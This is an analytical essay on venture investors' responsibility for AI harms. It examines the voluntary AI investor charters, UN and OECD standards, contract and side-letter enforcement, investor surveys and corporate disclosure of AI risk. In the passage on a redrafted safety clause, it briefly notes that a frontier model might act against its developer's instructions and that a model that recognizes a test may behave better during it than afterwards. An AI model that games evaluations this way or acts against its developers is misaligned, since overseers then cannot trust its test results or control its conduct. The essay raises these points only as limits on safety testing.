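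Replaceability can also become an excuse for investing. A careful investor may reason that a careless one would otherwise take its place. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given an account of funding Anthropic that raises this problem in practice. The reasoning is sound only if the careful investor then does something the careless one would not have done, such as insisting on tests or voting against a release.

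A fund that invests in an AI company chooses to take part and stands to profit, while the people the company harms do neither. That is a reason to make the fund contribute to their losses, even if its refusal to invest would have changed nothing, and whether or not the threat of liability would have made the company safer.

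## What the AI investor charters say and who could enforce them

Some venture firms have publicly accepted a share of responsibility for the AI companies they fund. Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a nonprofit coalition of technology founders and investors, published their best-known charter in November 2023. Hemant Taneja, the head of the venture firm General Catalyst, founded RIL with two former executives of Stripe, a payments company General Catalyst had invested in. The commitments are voluntary, so their value depends on what the signatories promised and whether anybody can hold them to it.

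### The Responsible Innovation Labs commitments

A start-up that adopts the commitments promises five things, which RIL's chief operating officer presented in Silicon Catalyst's *Welcome to our AI Wonderland* (2023), a webinar held two weeks after the launch:

1. Commit to responsible AI, with internal rules and the agreement of the whole company.
2. Be appropriately transparent about how its AI works.
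3. Forecast the risks and benefits of its products.
4. Audit and test "to ensure product safety".
5. Keep improving.

A 15-page protocol explains how to do this. According to Sherry, in *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*, the company would hold regular meetings where people from every part of the business discuss how it uses AI. It would assess a model's reliability, security, bias and data, then test the finished product regularly and keep people involved in decisions that use AI. For each new version, RIL also suggests publishing a "model card", a short document covering how the model is used and which safety tests it has had. This is sensible advice for a company with twenty employees and no safety staff, but Sherry's summary doesn't mention any test result that should stop a release.

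Investors promise much less. Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023) quotes their part of the text, in which they promise to "make reasonable efforts" to encourage the companies they fund to adopt the commitments, to "consult" the commitments when vetting AI start-ups, and to foster responsible practices afterwards. A fund could read the five commitments before a deal, find that the company met none of them, and invest anyway without breaking its promises.

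Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) had earlier seemed to want a stricter protocol. Its mid-2023 project outline, *Responsible AI Coalition*, described the future protocol as an "accountability mechanism" for start-ups and investors, with a part on "Auditing & Evidence of Trustworthiness". That October, *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use* (Confino, 2023) reported in Fortune that signatories would agree to disclose safety evaluations, submit to regular audits and carry out any improvements. The protocol that Sherry summarizes only suggests disclosure and has start-ups audit themselves.

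Fortune probably reported the protocol's advice as duties, though RIL may instead have weakened the text in the last six weeks. Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* had already described a draft in September that asked firms to "consider certain commitments" during due diligence and encourage their companies to do the same. The text investors signed in November is close to that draft.

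The Commerce Department said only that it had "provided feedback" about its priorities, although Fortune also wrote of an agreement between venture firms and the US government. Axios corrected *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) to clarify that the department is not part of RIL. Still, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, a former venture capitalist, helped launch the commitments in San Francisco. In Government Technology's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles with Federal Backing*, Raimondo argues that the promises the White House had already collected from the biggest AI companies were not enough. President Biden had just ordered safety evaluations for the most powerful models, and the commitments were supposed to reach the thousands of start-ups the order did not cover. A senior Commerce official told Axios that such promises could be a "bridge to regulation", while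 some investors hoped they would prevent it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### Who signed

The launch list had 35 investors, including General Catalyst, Felicis, IVP, Insight Partners and Lux Capital, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023). Three months later, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler told clients in *AI Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development* (2024) that more than 100 venture funds "and others in the technology industry" had signed, so the total includes an unknown number of signatories that are not investors.

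Most of the largest AI funders of the time seem not to have signed. Amnesty and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre looked at the ten biggest venture firms with investments in generative AI and at two accelerators, which give very young companies small sums and training. They name only General Catalyst and Insight Partners as signatories. The other ten include Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, Lightspeed, Founders Fund, Tiger Global and the accelerator Y Combinator. By May 2023 the twelve had made 109 generative AI investments, including 37 by Y Combinator and 11 by General Catalyst and Insight together.

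The commitments also suit young companies better than frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the project while RIL was drafting it, but both had already made promises to the White House. RIL did not design the commitments for the cloud companies and sovereign funds that invest in those two developers either.

### The backlash from founders and investors

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, reposted an announcement of the commitments with the words "Absolutely not." PYMNTS (2023) reported that some people in AI had cancelled meetings with venture firms over the pledge, and that one chief executive thanked RIL for a "very helpful list to not accept money from". These anecdotes come from the first few days, and it is hard to know whether any signatory lost a deal it wanted.

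Some of the objections were good. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group Fast.ai, pointed out that nobody can "ensure" the safety of a general-purpose model. Its possible uses are endless, so tests can find dangers but cannot rule them out. He thought trying to ensure safety would probably reduce it. Other critics worried about the effect on open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Developers cannot supervise what others do with a downloaded model, so requiring developers to guarantee safety would favour large companies that keep their models private. Many also doubted that venture investors were competent to audit a model.

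The Ben's Bites newsletter item *Responsible Innovation Lab* complained about vague definitions, while Howard thought the pledge demanded too much. Both complaints arise because the fourth commitment sets a goal without specifying a test. Howard's argument is a strong reason to promise something narrower, such as testing for particular dangers before a release, but a weaker reason to promise nothing.

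Taneja replied the next day, defending open source and distinguishing a company's internal governance from regulation. Not all signatories kept to that distinction. In Venture Daily's *Top VC Firms Unite to Create Protocol*, Ganesh Bell of Insight Partners says "This is not regulation", but Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital expects the group's work to lead to regulation. His expectation gives some support to critics who suspected investors of helping to write rules for everyone else.

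Farshchi also told Axios that Lux had a commercial reason to sign, because it wants people to adopt its companies' products widely and they will do so if they feel safe. Like Andreessen Horowitz's fear of a public backlash, this reason applies only to harms that customers hear about.

### Whether the programme is still active

Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) said in a tax filing, which appears in Impala's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc*, that it was now focusing on putting the commitments into practice. There is little public sign that it did so for long. In the nineteen months after the launch, RIL listed three new items in its newsletter: an elections playbook, some advice after the 2024 election and, in June 2025, an essay called "Growth, for Good". The Startups and Society Initiative, which merged into RIL, announced a RIL summit for September 2025 and described the organization's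 work as coaching, practical frameworks and community for founders. It is unclear whether anybody still runs the investor commitments in 2026, and none of the later activity involved checking whether investors had kept them.

### Paladin's stronger wording

The venture firm Paladin Capital Group leads the signatories of another charter, the *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*. Most of the 21 signatories specialise in security and defence, and they include the NATO Innovation Fund. Most of the charter's 14 commitments begin with "Ensure that companies we invest in". Signatories promise to ensure, for example, that their companies test AI models robustly, follow the risk frameworks of the American standards agency NIST, and look for "potentially dangerous emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that appear without anyone having planned them. A company that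 finds such a danger should reduce the risk and share information with "appropriate entities".

This appears to be far more than RIL's investors promised, and the signatories also mention a new "duty of care" for AI. But they promise only their "best efforts to achieve these goals if at all possible". An American court would probably read such a phrase in a signed contract as requiring reasonable steps, but this is a public declaration, and it isn't clear who could sue to enforce it.

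The commitments also apply only to new investments that the signatory leads. A fund that puts $40 million into a $100 million round led by another firm has no obligations under them, and its existing investments are exempt too. This limit is partly reasonable because the lead investor has the most say over the terms. But a signatory can avoid the commitments in almost any deal by letting another firm lead.

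The signatories in Paladin's group mainly want to keep technology away from hostile states and criminals, know who their co-investors are, and sell only to countries that abide by international law "as recognized by the United States". A company that made a reckless product for American consumers would conflict with some of the 14 commitments, such as those on testing and privacy, but it is not the main danger the signatories had in mind. They say they might put the commitments into effect through due diligence, clauses in the investment contract "where appropriate", and board oversight. The clauses would make the biggest difference, because a court can enforce them.

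### The 2025 toolkit and other documents

In December 2025, the investor networks Reframe Venture and ImpactVC and the Project Liberty Institute released a toolkit for checking AI companies. The institute campaigns for people to have more control over their data. According to its *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025), the toolkit consists of questions that a fund can add to its usual due diligence, adapted to the company's sector and stage. They cover the company's strengths and blind spots, its governance, and how much it depends on other firms' data and models. For instance, a start-up built on one supplier's model may be in trouble if the supplier changes the model or raises the price.

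In its *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025), Reframe Venture calls the toolkit a first version and warns funds not to send it to founders as a form, because it is meant to help investors decide what to ask. Reframe Venture promises "no superintelligence talk" in an accompanying primer on how AI works. Nobody signs the toolkit, so it creates no obligation, but it may change a meeting with a founder more than a signature would.

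Other investors have produced documents of both kinds. Radical Ventures, a Canadian firm that signed the RIL commitments, published its own due diligence framework for anyone to use and encouraged other funds to contribute redacted cases. Santa Clara University's *Responsible AI Venture Council* recruited venture investors in 2023 to draft guidelines over five online meetings. In March 2024 the investor Ron Conway and the firm SV Angel released an open letter in which signatories promised to work towards better AI, which is so broad a promise that it is almost impossible to break. TechTarget counted more than 300 signatories, including OpenAI and Google.

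The three main documents compare as follows.

| | RIL commitments | Paladin principles | Reframe toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes a promise | Investors that sign, and start-ups that adopt the five commitments | 21 investment firms | Nobody |
| Which investments count | AI start-ups the investor is considering or already holds | New investments that the signatory leads | Any AI deal, if the fund chooses |
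| What the investor must do | Make reasonable efforts to encourage, consult and foster | Use best efforts on 14 commitments, mainly in due diligence | Nothing; it offers questions to ask |
| Who checks | The signatories themselves | The signatories themselves | Nobody |
| What follows a breach | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | There is nothing to breach |
| Catastrophic risk | Not named in the five commitments | Partly, through dangerous capabilities, misuse and national security | Not a theme of the launch announcement |

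### The UN and OECD standards

Amnesty judged venture firms by a different standard, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed these principles in 2011, and they apply to every business, including investors, whether or not it has signed anything, although no court enforces them directly. What a business should do about a harm depends on its connection to the harm.

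Suppose a fund owns 23% of a start-up whose chatbot encourages some teenagers to hurt themselves. If the fund only holds the shares, the harm is "directly linked" to it through a business relationship. It should use whatever leverage it has to make the company stop, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider selling if nothing works. If the fund's partner on the board pressed for the removal of age checks because they slowed growth, the fund has contributed to the harm. It should stop contributing and help remedy the harm, which may mean compensating the victims. A fund would cause harm only through its own conduct, for example if the software it uses to screen start-ups discriminated against women.

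In 2017 advice on banks, the UN human rights office explained that a financier that knows about a harm and does nothing may, over time, move from being linked to the harm to contributing to it. This gives investors a reason to act on what they find, but it may also tempt them not to look. The office tried to prevent that by also asking whether the financier should have known about the harm.

This suits venture capital better than a rule based on shareholding size, because a small investor can do a lot of harm by pushing for speed, while a large one may have argued against it. The Guiding Principles also tell a business that cannot address every harm at once to start with the most severe, judged by how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether anyone can undo them. An investor who followed that advice would put catastrophic AI risks near the top, even though the principles predate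 those risks. But the principles don't explain how to judge the likelihood of such a catastrophe.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has similar standards in its guidelines for multinational companies. Amnesty points out that a 2023 update extended the guidelines' due diligence expectations to the "development, financing, sale, licensing, trade and use of technology". OECD due diligence is a cycle in which a business adopts a policy, identifies harms, prevents or reduces them, tracks and reports the results, and helps remedy any harm it caused or contributed to. OECD guidance for institutional investors from 2017 says that even a minority shareholding can link an investor to a harm.

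Governments that adopt the guidelines must set up an office, called a National Contact Point, that hears complaints against companies. Anyone with a legitimate interest can complain, including a campaign group acting for people a product has hurt. The office can offer mediation and publish a statement, but it cannot award damages or force anyone to take part. The investor charters offer outsiders even less, because someone harmed by a start-up has no recourse under the RIL commitments, even if a venture fund that backs the start-up has signed them.

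### A limited partner's side letter

A pension fund could turn a charter promise into a contract by writing it into a side letter before it commits its money. Inclusive Capitalism (2025) offers pension funds model language for agreements with fund managers, covering environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors in general. Under one option, the manager systematically checks whether these factors are financially material. That check would miss dangers to third parties that never cost the company money. Under another, the manager avoids or sells investments that do not fit the pension fund's aims, which could work if the letter specifies exactly which AI companies those are.

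The main difficulty in enforcing a safety commitment is that a breach may cause the investor no financial loss. Suppose a pension fund commits $50 million to a $500 million venture fund, and the side letter requires an independent safety test before every AI investment. The venture fund skips the test and puts $20 million into a start-up, whose value triples. The pension fund has made money, so a court would find no loss to compensate, even if the product has harmed its users.

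A better letter would let the pension fund refuse to pay its $2 million share of any untested deal. The venture fund could still collect that money from its other backers, but it would have to explain why to them. The letter could also require a yearly report on which companies had a test, which the pension fund could use to help it decide whether to invest again.

Few limited partners can insist on such terms with the most popular firms. But participants at a Reframe summit at Stanford in November 2025 thought that limited partners have more power than they realize, particularly while many venture firms are struggling to raise money. Reframe says that some big limited partners already require reporting on AI. The managers of Oxford's and Princeton's endowments have joined RIL, so they would be natural candidates to ask for more than its investor commitments contain.

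### A safety term in the investment contract

The venture fund can in turn put a safety term into its contract with the start-up. Amnesty wants funds to include a commitment to human rights in their term sheets, but the commitment would be binding only if the final contracts also included it.

A fund that holds such a promise may not want to enforce it. Suing the start-up for damages would take money out of a company the fund partly owns, and delaying a launch could lose the extreme success on which its returns depend. Contracts also commonly let a majority of the preferred shareholders waive the company's promises, so a careful investor with a third of the preferred shares could negotiate a clause and then have the other shareholders waive it.

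Holding back part of the money works better because the fund does not need a court to enforce it. If half of a $20 million investment is due only after the company has passed a test, the founders have a $10 million incentive to arrange one. This works only with founders who have no better offer, and it does not cover versions of the product released after the company has received all the money.

People harmed by the product normally cannot enforce the clause because they are not parties to the contract. The fund and the company could give them that right, but neither has much reason to invite lawsuits.

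### A claim that the pledge misled a fund's backers

A limited partner could perhaps sue for securities fraud, claiming that it invested because the venture firm falsely promised to be responsible about AI. To win damages in the United States, the partner would have to prove that the firm knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important, and that the partner relied on the statement and lost money as a result. A partner that committed its money in 2021 cannot have relied on a pledge from November 2023. Courts also usually find that no sensible investor would rely on vague statements of good intentions.

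The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment managers, has an easier task. Its rules forbid managers to mislead the investors in their funds, and it does not have to show that anybody lost money. In 2023 an American subsidiary of the German asset manager DWS agreed to pay $19 million because it had told clients that ESG factors were part of its research process but had not done enough to make sure its staff followed that process. A venture firm could face the same charge if it told its backers that it ran a safety test before every AI investment and did not do so.

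A firm that promised "reasonable efforts" to "foster" responsible practices would be much safer from such a claim, since a single workshop for founders might count as keeping the promise. Lawyers therefore have a reason to remove specifics from any pledge. The claim is useful mainly against firms that made precise pledges, which are probably not the worst firms.

### Expulsion by the organizer

The organizer of a charter could publicly remove a signatory that breaks it, but RIL left enforcement to the signatories. Its executive director, Gaurab Bansal, hoped that founders would watch the investors, "and vice versa". However, a founder who has just taken an investor's money is unlikely to report that the investor asked too few questions about safety.

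To enforce its charter better, an organizer would need information, money and some independence. Signatories would have to report what they had done, and someone would have to check the reports. RIL's tax filing lists about $497,000 for its programme in 2022, or roughly $5,000 for each of 100 signatories. That might pay for someone to read a report, but probably not for an inspection. Independence would also be a problem, because Taneja runs one of the firms that RIL would have to judge.

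The threat of expulsion works only if signatories value membership. Some founders treated the RIL list as a list of investors to avoid, so expulsion would make a firm more attractive to them. A signatory under pressure could also leave, as several large banks left their climate alliance. The threat would be much stronger if limited partners refused to invest in firms that were not on the list, since an expelled firm would then lose their capital.

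### One pledge redrafted as a clause

RIL's fourth commitment is that a start-up will audit and test its products to ensure that they are safe. For a company that makes a chatbot for the public, an investor could replace it with something like this:

> Before the Company first releases the Product, and before it replaces the model on which the Product runs, an outside laboratory will test the Product for the dangers listed in Schedule A, using the methods and pass marks set out there. Neither the Company nor any of its investors may own a stake in the laboratory. The laboratory will send its full report to the Board and to the Investor at least 14 days before the release. If the Product misses a pass mark, the Company will not release it until it passes a new test. The Investor will pay the second half of its investment only after the Product has passed its first test. No shareholder vote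 can waive this clause without the Investor's written consent. Every January the Investor will tell its limited partners how many releases needed a test, how many had one, and whether it consented to any waiver.

Schedule A might list encouragement of self-harm, sexual conversations with children and leaks of private data. For each danger, it would set the number of test conversations the laboratory runs and the number of failures allowed. An outsider could then check two dates and a number to tell whether the company had kept its promise. The clause also meets Howard's objection, because the company promises to pass particular tests rather than guaranteeing that the product is safe.

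The clause requires the company to have the test done, which an ordinary right to information would not do. The veto over waivers stops the other shareholders from waiving the clause, and the limited partners learn from the January report if the investor itself has given way. The contract permits the report, so the investor does not breach confidentiality by sending it.

If each set of tests cost $0.5 million, it would use about 2.6% of the median Series A round of $19.4 million. A company that replaced its model four times a year would spend more than a tenth of the round on tests, so the parties might agree on a shorter test for small changes. Writing Schedule A is a harder problem. Experts could now write a useful list of tests for a chatbot aimed at teenagers, but they would disagree about which tests to run on a frontier model that might act against its developer's instructions or help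 someone build a weapon, and about what a pass would prove. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better during it than afterwards.

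## What surveys show about venture investors' practice

An investor needs to understand AI fairly well to write a clause like that, and many venture investors doubt that they do. Reframe Venture, ImpactVC and the Project Liberty Institute, the three groups behind the 2025 toolkit, surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026. The groups also interviewed 30 venture investors and limited partners, who together manage more than $500 billion.

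### Belief and practice in the Reframe survey

Fehlinger (2026), in *Pioneering VC Survey*, reports that 73% of respondents expect companies that handle data and AI more responsibly to do better financially. The figure was 83% among investors with over five years' experience.

About 41 of the 56 investors surveyed believe that responsible AI is good business, but only about eight (14%) rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as "good", according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an article by Reframe's research lead, Oliver Nixon. Just 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house, while 74% felt confident about ESG issues in general. UK Private Capital (2026), the trade association for British private equity and venture firms, adds that fewer than half include responsible AI in their due diligence.

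This gap is odd, because an investor who expects careful companies to earn more has a financial reason to check how careful they are. Nixon attributes it mostly to lack of knowledge, and also to uncertainty about regulation, which frustrated respondents more than the cost of compliance. Alternatively, investors may not hold the belief strongly, since agreeing with it in a survey commits them to nothing. Asking how many deals they had turned down because of a company's weak AI practices would reveal more.

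The belief is also about profit, so it may not extend to harm that customers never notice. However, 84% of respondents were concerned that AI could disempower the people who use it. Neither Fehlinger nor Nixon gives a figure for catastrophic risk.

The most popular idea in the survey was investing in companies that sell tools for testing, securing and governing AI, which 91% of respondents saw as a significant opportunity. More money for such companies could make AI safer. But a fund can invest in a testing company without ever asking a chatbot start-up in its portfolio to hire a tester.

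### A small sample of sympathetic investors

The organizers sent the survey to their own communities. The Project Liberty Institute puts Reframe's community at 500 venture investors and ImpactVC's at more than 700 members. In December 2025, Reframe Venture told its newsletter readers that 50 investors had completed the anonymous survey, which took eight to ten minutes. It hoped for 100 and asked readers to pass the survey on, but the final total was 56. Even if the two communities overlapped completely, at most about one member in twelve replied.

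The 56 respondents belong to networks for responsible investors, or heard about the survey through them, and cared enough to answer, so they are not a random sample of the industry. Even with a random sample this small, the true figure behind the 14% could plausibly lie anywhere between 7% and 26%, and the one behind the 73% between 60% and 83%.

Their confidence about ESG suggests that they are unusual among venture investors. ILPA's *Engaging Venture Capital GPs on ESG* (2023), a guide from an association of limited partners, cites a 2021 review of 122 venture firms in which only 16% to 24% made ESG part of their investment practices. Feeling confident about ESG is different from acting on it, and practice may have changed since 2021. Still, the figure for a typical group of venture investors would probably have been lower than 74%.

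The 73% who think responsible AI pays and the share who include it in due diligence are therefore both probably too high for the industry as a whole. If fewer than half of these interested investors ask about responsible AI, the rest of the industry is unlikely to do better. The 14% is harder to interpret, because people who have studied AI risk may judge their own firms strictly, while a partner who has never thought about it may be quite satisfied.

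The organizers also have an interest in the result. Reframe offers training and a due diligence tool, and a finding that investors are keen but unprepared helps promote both. The finding may still be right, and anonymity gave respondents less reason to flatter themselves. The much larger figures reported with it, such as 200 funds and 80 limited partners with more than $6 trillion, count everyone the project reached through events and research, not just those who answered the survey.

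### What twelve firms had published by 2023

Reviewing what firms publish avoids self-selection, because a firm cannot opt out. Amnesty International and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reviewed ten large venture firms and two accelerators this way in 2023. They wrote to all twelve in May to ask about their human rights checks, and again in November to share the findings. None replied, so the scores are based entirely on public documents.

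Reviewers scored each firm on what were in effect eight questions, two under each of four headings: public commitment, written policy, due diligence, and support for companies after investing. In each pair, one question was about responsible investment or technology in general and the other was specifically about human rights. On each question, a firm got two points for something already in place, one for something partial or planned, and none if the reviewers found nothing, for a maximum score of 16.

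Nine of the twelve firms scored zero, including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and Y Combinator. Those nine had made 88 of the group's 109 generative AI investments. Three firms had publicly committed to considering responsible technology. Only one mentioned human rights in its commitment, one checked for human rights problems before investing, and one already supported its companies on responsible technology.

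| Heading (4 points each) | General Catalyst | Insight Partners | Techstars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public commitment | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Written policy | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Due diligence | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Support after investing | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total out of 16 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

General Catalyst and Insight Partners had signed the Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) commitments a month before the review came out. Both scored well above the nine firms that scored zero, but this doesn't show that signatories behave better, because each received its only policy point for signing. General Catalyst's point for supporting companies also came from its work with RIL, although the firm gave no details of that support. Without those two points it would have scored four, three of them for statements of values on its website.

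Insight Partners had more in place, and most of it predated the pledge. It adopted an ESG policy in 2015. It pays an outside adviser to assess ESG risks at every new investment, then follows up with managers to see whether they act on the recommendations. This may do little to address AI risk, because the checks Amnesty describes mostly concern compliance with privacy law. But the firm already had a process and staff when it signed, so these cannot be a result of the pledge.

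Techstars, which Amnesty does not list as a signatory, scored highest. Its 2022 policy lists activities it will not fund. Techstars screens applicants to its accelerators against that list, and a company involved in any of those activities is ineligible. RIL's promise to "consult" its commitments sets no requirement that anyone could fail to meet.

The review came too soon after the signing to show whether the pledge later changed anything, which would require scoring the same firms again. It also measured what firms publish, so a firm that checked every deal thoroughly but published nothing about it would score zero. Amnesty acknowledges this, and its letters gave firms a chance to correct the record, but a firm's lawyers may advise against answering a campaign group regardless of what the firm does. The scoring also reflects Amnesty's own concerns. Half the points depend on human rights,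 so a firm that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities without using human rights language would struggle to score above eight.

### Whether limited partners can judge venture firms

Limited partners can ask for information that a venture firm does not publish, but they seem to know even less about AI than the firms do. The Project Liberty Institute and VentureESG surveyed limited partners and released the results at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. VentureESG is an investor network whose chief executive and research lead now hold the same jobs at Reframe. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports that three-quarters of respondents saw the harmful side effects of data and AI as a significant long-term investment risk. Only 19% thought they had enough expertise to develop an approach to investing responsibly in data and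 AI, compared with 75% for ESG in general. One European state investor said that "we simply don't really understand yet what good looks like".

ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* draws on researchers' conversations with 26 of the world's largest institutional backers of venture funds, including the European Investment Fund. It reports that these backers tend to rely on venture managers' knowledge of AI, while recognizing that they cannot properly evaluate those managers. The Reframe survey suggests that many of the managers lack that knowledge too.

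This sample is even smaller than the sample of 56 venture investors. The published percentages cannot all come from 26 answers, because no whole number out of 26 rounds to 75%. They would all fit 16 respondents, in which case the 19% would represent three institutions. The respondents were also willing to discuss responsible investing with people who promote it, so other limited partners may well know less.

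Limited partners' ignorance is easier to fix than their fear of losing access to funds. Of the limited partners, 88% wanted ready-made questions about data and AI to put to venture funds, and 75% were interested in training. But while researching a paper on venture capital for the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed investor network, Pandian and Dunbar heard that some limited partners were afraid to press fund managers on commercial or ESG issues in case the managers shut them out. They describe this evidence as anecdotal, but it is consistent with a market in which a few funds can choose their backers.

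Still, there are some signs of pressure. About half of the venture investors in the Reframe survey expected responsible AI to come up when they next raised a fund. Nixon writes that American limited partners now ask directly about AI risk and avoid the politically awkward label ESG. European funds said the pressure on them was high but had not noticeably grown.

How much limited partners achieve by questioning a fund depends on what they ask. Reframe suggests they start by asking how the fund thinks about responsible AI. This is a reasonable opening question, but any competent fund-raiser can prepare a fluent answer, and a pension fund without expertise would struggle to tell whether the answer was good. The pension fund could learn more by asking how many of the fund's AI companies had an outside safety test last year, and what happened to those that failed.

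Large investors in general may not have decided what they want from AI companies. In October 2026, a coalition with more than $11 trillion in assets asked companies for published AI policies, board oversight, evidence that they carry the policies out, and assessments of their impact. A company could meet all four requests with a policy that permits almost anything. In *What do investors believe about AI?*, Caldecott (2026) welcomes the coalition's statement but notes that it leaves out the issues on which investors disagree, including whether developers should release their most powerful models openly. Caldecott thinks few investors have worked out their beliefs about AI and fewer still have written them down. This impression comes from conferences and from work on a framework that Caldecott wants investors to use, so it is weaker evidence than a survey.

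### Whom AI risk experts hold responsible

Experts have often discussed who should deal with AI risk, but the largest recent study of their views did not ask about investors. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can revise their own.

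The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The seven were developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialized AI, organizations that deploy AI, infrastructure providers, governance bodies, users, and other people whom AI affects. The study included investment firms in the finance sector, but the experts rated sectors only on how vulnerable they were. The study therefore doesn't support either side of the argument about investors' responsibility.

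Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, got median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. People affected by AI got 2 or 3 for most, even though the experts thought them among the most vulnerable. The experts gave infrastructure providers comparatively little responsibility. These ratings are more useful for thinking about investors, because infrastructure providers and investors both supply something developers cannot do without, and both are only distantly connected to the harm. Saeri and colleagues think disagreement over such cases is mostly about values, because it depends on how much people blame a distant cause. Some cloud companies are also large shareholders in AI developers, but the experts rated them only as suppliers.

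Investors would also be difficult to rate on a single scale. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for one score covering all three. A fund that leads a start-up's Series A round may strongly influence how fast the company grows but have almost no ability to test its model, and whether it has an obligation is disputed. Separate scores would have been more helpful, and Saeri and colleagues list the single score as a limitation.

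One of the risks the experts considered most severe was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to release AI and take less care as a result. Investors pay for much of this race. The experts put the chance of it causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 16.6% if governments and organizations carry on as they are. With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell to about 7%. Specialists in a risk tend to give higher probabilities than professional forecasters do, so the size of the drop is probably more informative than either number. It would be worth asking experts whether precautions by investors could account for any of that drop.

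### How little companies disclose about AI risk

An investor without expertise could try to rely on what companies publish, but most large companies publish very little about AI risk. For *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the same research group examined 539 public documents from 200 listed companies: the 100 largest in the world and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They looked for any statement that recognized one of the 24 risks, whether or not the company was doing anything about it. Language models did the first round of coding, and people checked every result.

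By this generous standard, 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the share among the 1,000 largest is 62%, plus or minus about eight points. Five risks made up more than half of everything companies acknowledged: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and damage to the value of human creativity. Almost no company mentioned competitive dynamics or dangerous capabilities, which the experts considered among the most severe risks.

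An investor worried about those risks would learn little even from companies that build general-purpose models. Of these companies, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values. Companies in the roles that experts held most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to mention it.

These figures are a poor measure of how safe the companies are, because a company may manage a risk without writing about it, or write about it and do nothing. They show much more reliably what an outside shareholder can find out. Of the 173 companies that received the researchers' email inviting them to correct errors or add missing documents, 16 responded.

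The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed when the researchers chose the companies in December 2025. Listing will bring more disclosure. Anthropic filed a registration statement in October 2026, and American securities law requires that document to describe the main risks of buying the shares. But a company can meet that requirement by explaining how an accident might lead to lawsuits or lost customers, without estimating the harm to anyone else.

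Start-ups usually publish even less than listed companies, though their investors can ask questions in private. Saeri and colleagues want every company to report on a standard set of AI risks, with additions for its industry and its role in AI, and to state what it is doing about each. They cite Britain, where listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report those emissions. Emissions are easy to compare from year to year because companies count them in tonnes, but misalignment has no comparable unit. A company could therefore report on it every year without giving investors anything to measure.

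## Whether earlier investor pledges changed behaviour

The AI investor charters are only a few years old, and nobody collects the records that would show whether they changed what investors do. Better records exist for some older pledges. Researchers have compared signatories of the Principles for Responsible Investment with other investors, and members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with other banks.

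These comparisons can mislead. A fund may sign a pledge because it already meets its terms, and it will then look better than other funds even if signing changed nothing. A fairer test is whether signatories improved more after signing than similar funds that did not sign.

### The Principles for Responsible Investment

A group of large institutional investors launched the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) with UN support in 2006. By the end of 2021 the PRI had close to 4,000 signatories, which managed over $120 trillion. Signatories promise to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they invest, use their rights as owners, ask companies for disclosure, promote the principles, work together and report on their progress. They must pay a fee and publish a report every year. Nobody has to audit the report, and until 2020 the PRI did not remove signatories for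 missing its minimum requirements.

Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022), in *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?*, compared 684 signatories with other institutions, using records of the shares they held between 2003 and 2017. They averaged the ratings of three agencies to give each company an ESG score, then calculated a score for each investor:

portfolio score = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ

where wᵢ is the fraction of the portfolio in company i and sᵢ is that company's score. An investor with 60% of its money in a company that scores 1 and 40% in a company that scores −0.5 gets 0.4.

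Outside the United States, signatories' portfolios scored about 13% of a standard deviation higher than those of other investors. If scores follow a bell curve, that difference would move an average investor from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. American signatories scored no better than other American investors.

Some of the difference outside the United States could come from the kind of investor that signs. Large institutions and those from countries where people care more about environmental and social issues were more likely to join. Gibson Brandon and colleagues therefore matched each signatory with a similar non-signatory and followed both from three years before the signing to three years after. Signatories outside the United States improved by about 14% of a standard deviation relative to their matches, while American signatories did not improve.

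This is fairly good evidence that signing had an effect outside the United States, but some investors might have signed when they had already decided to change their portfolios. Across all countries, social scores improved but environmental scores did not. An investor can also raise its score by selling low-rated shares and buying high-rated ones, which gives the low-rated companies different owners without changing how they operate.

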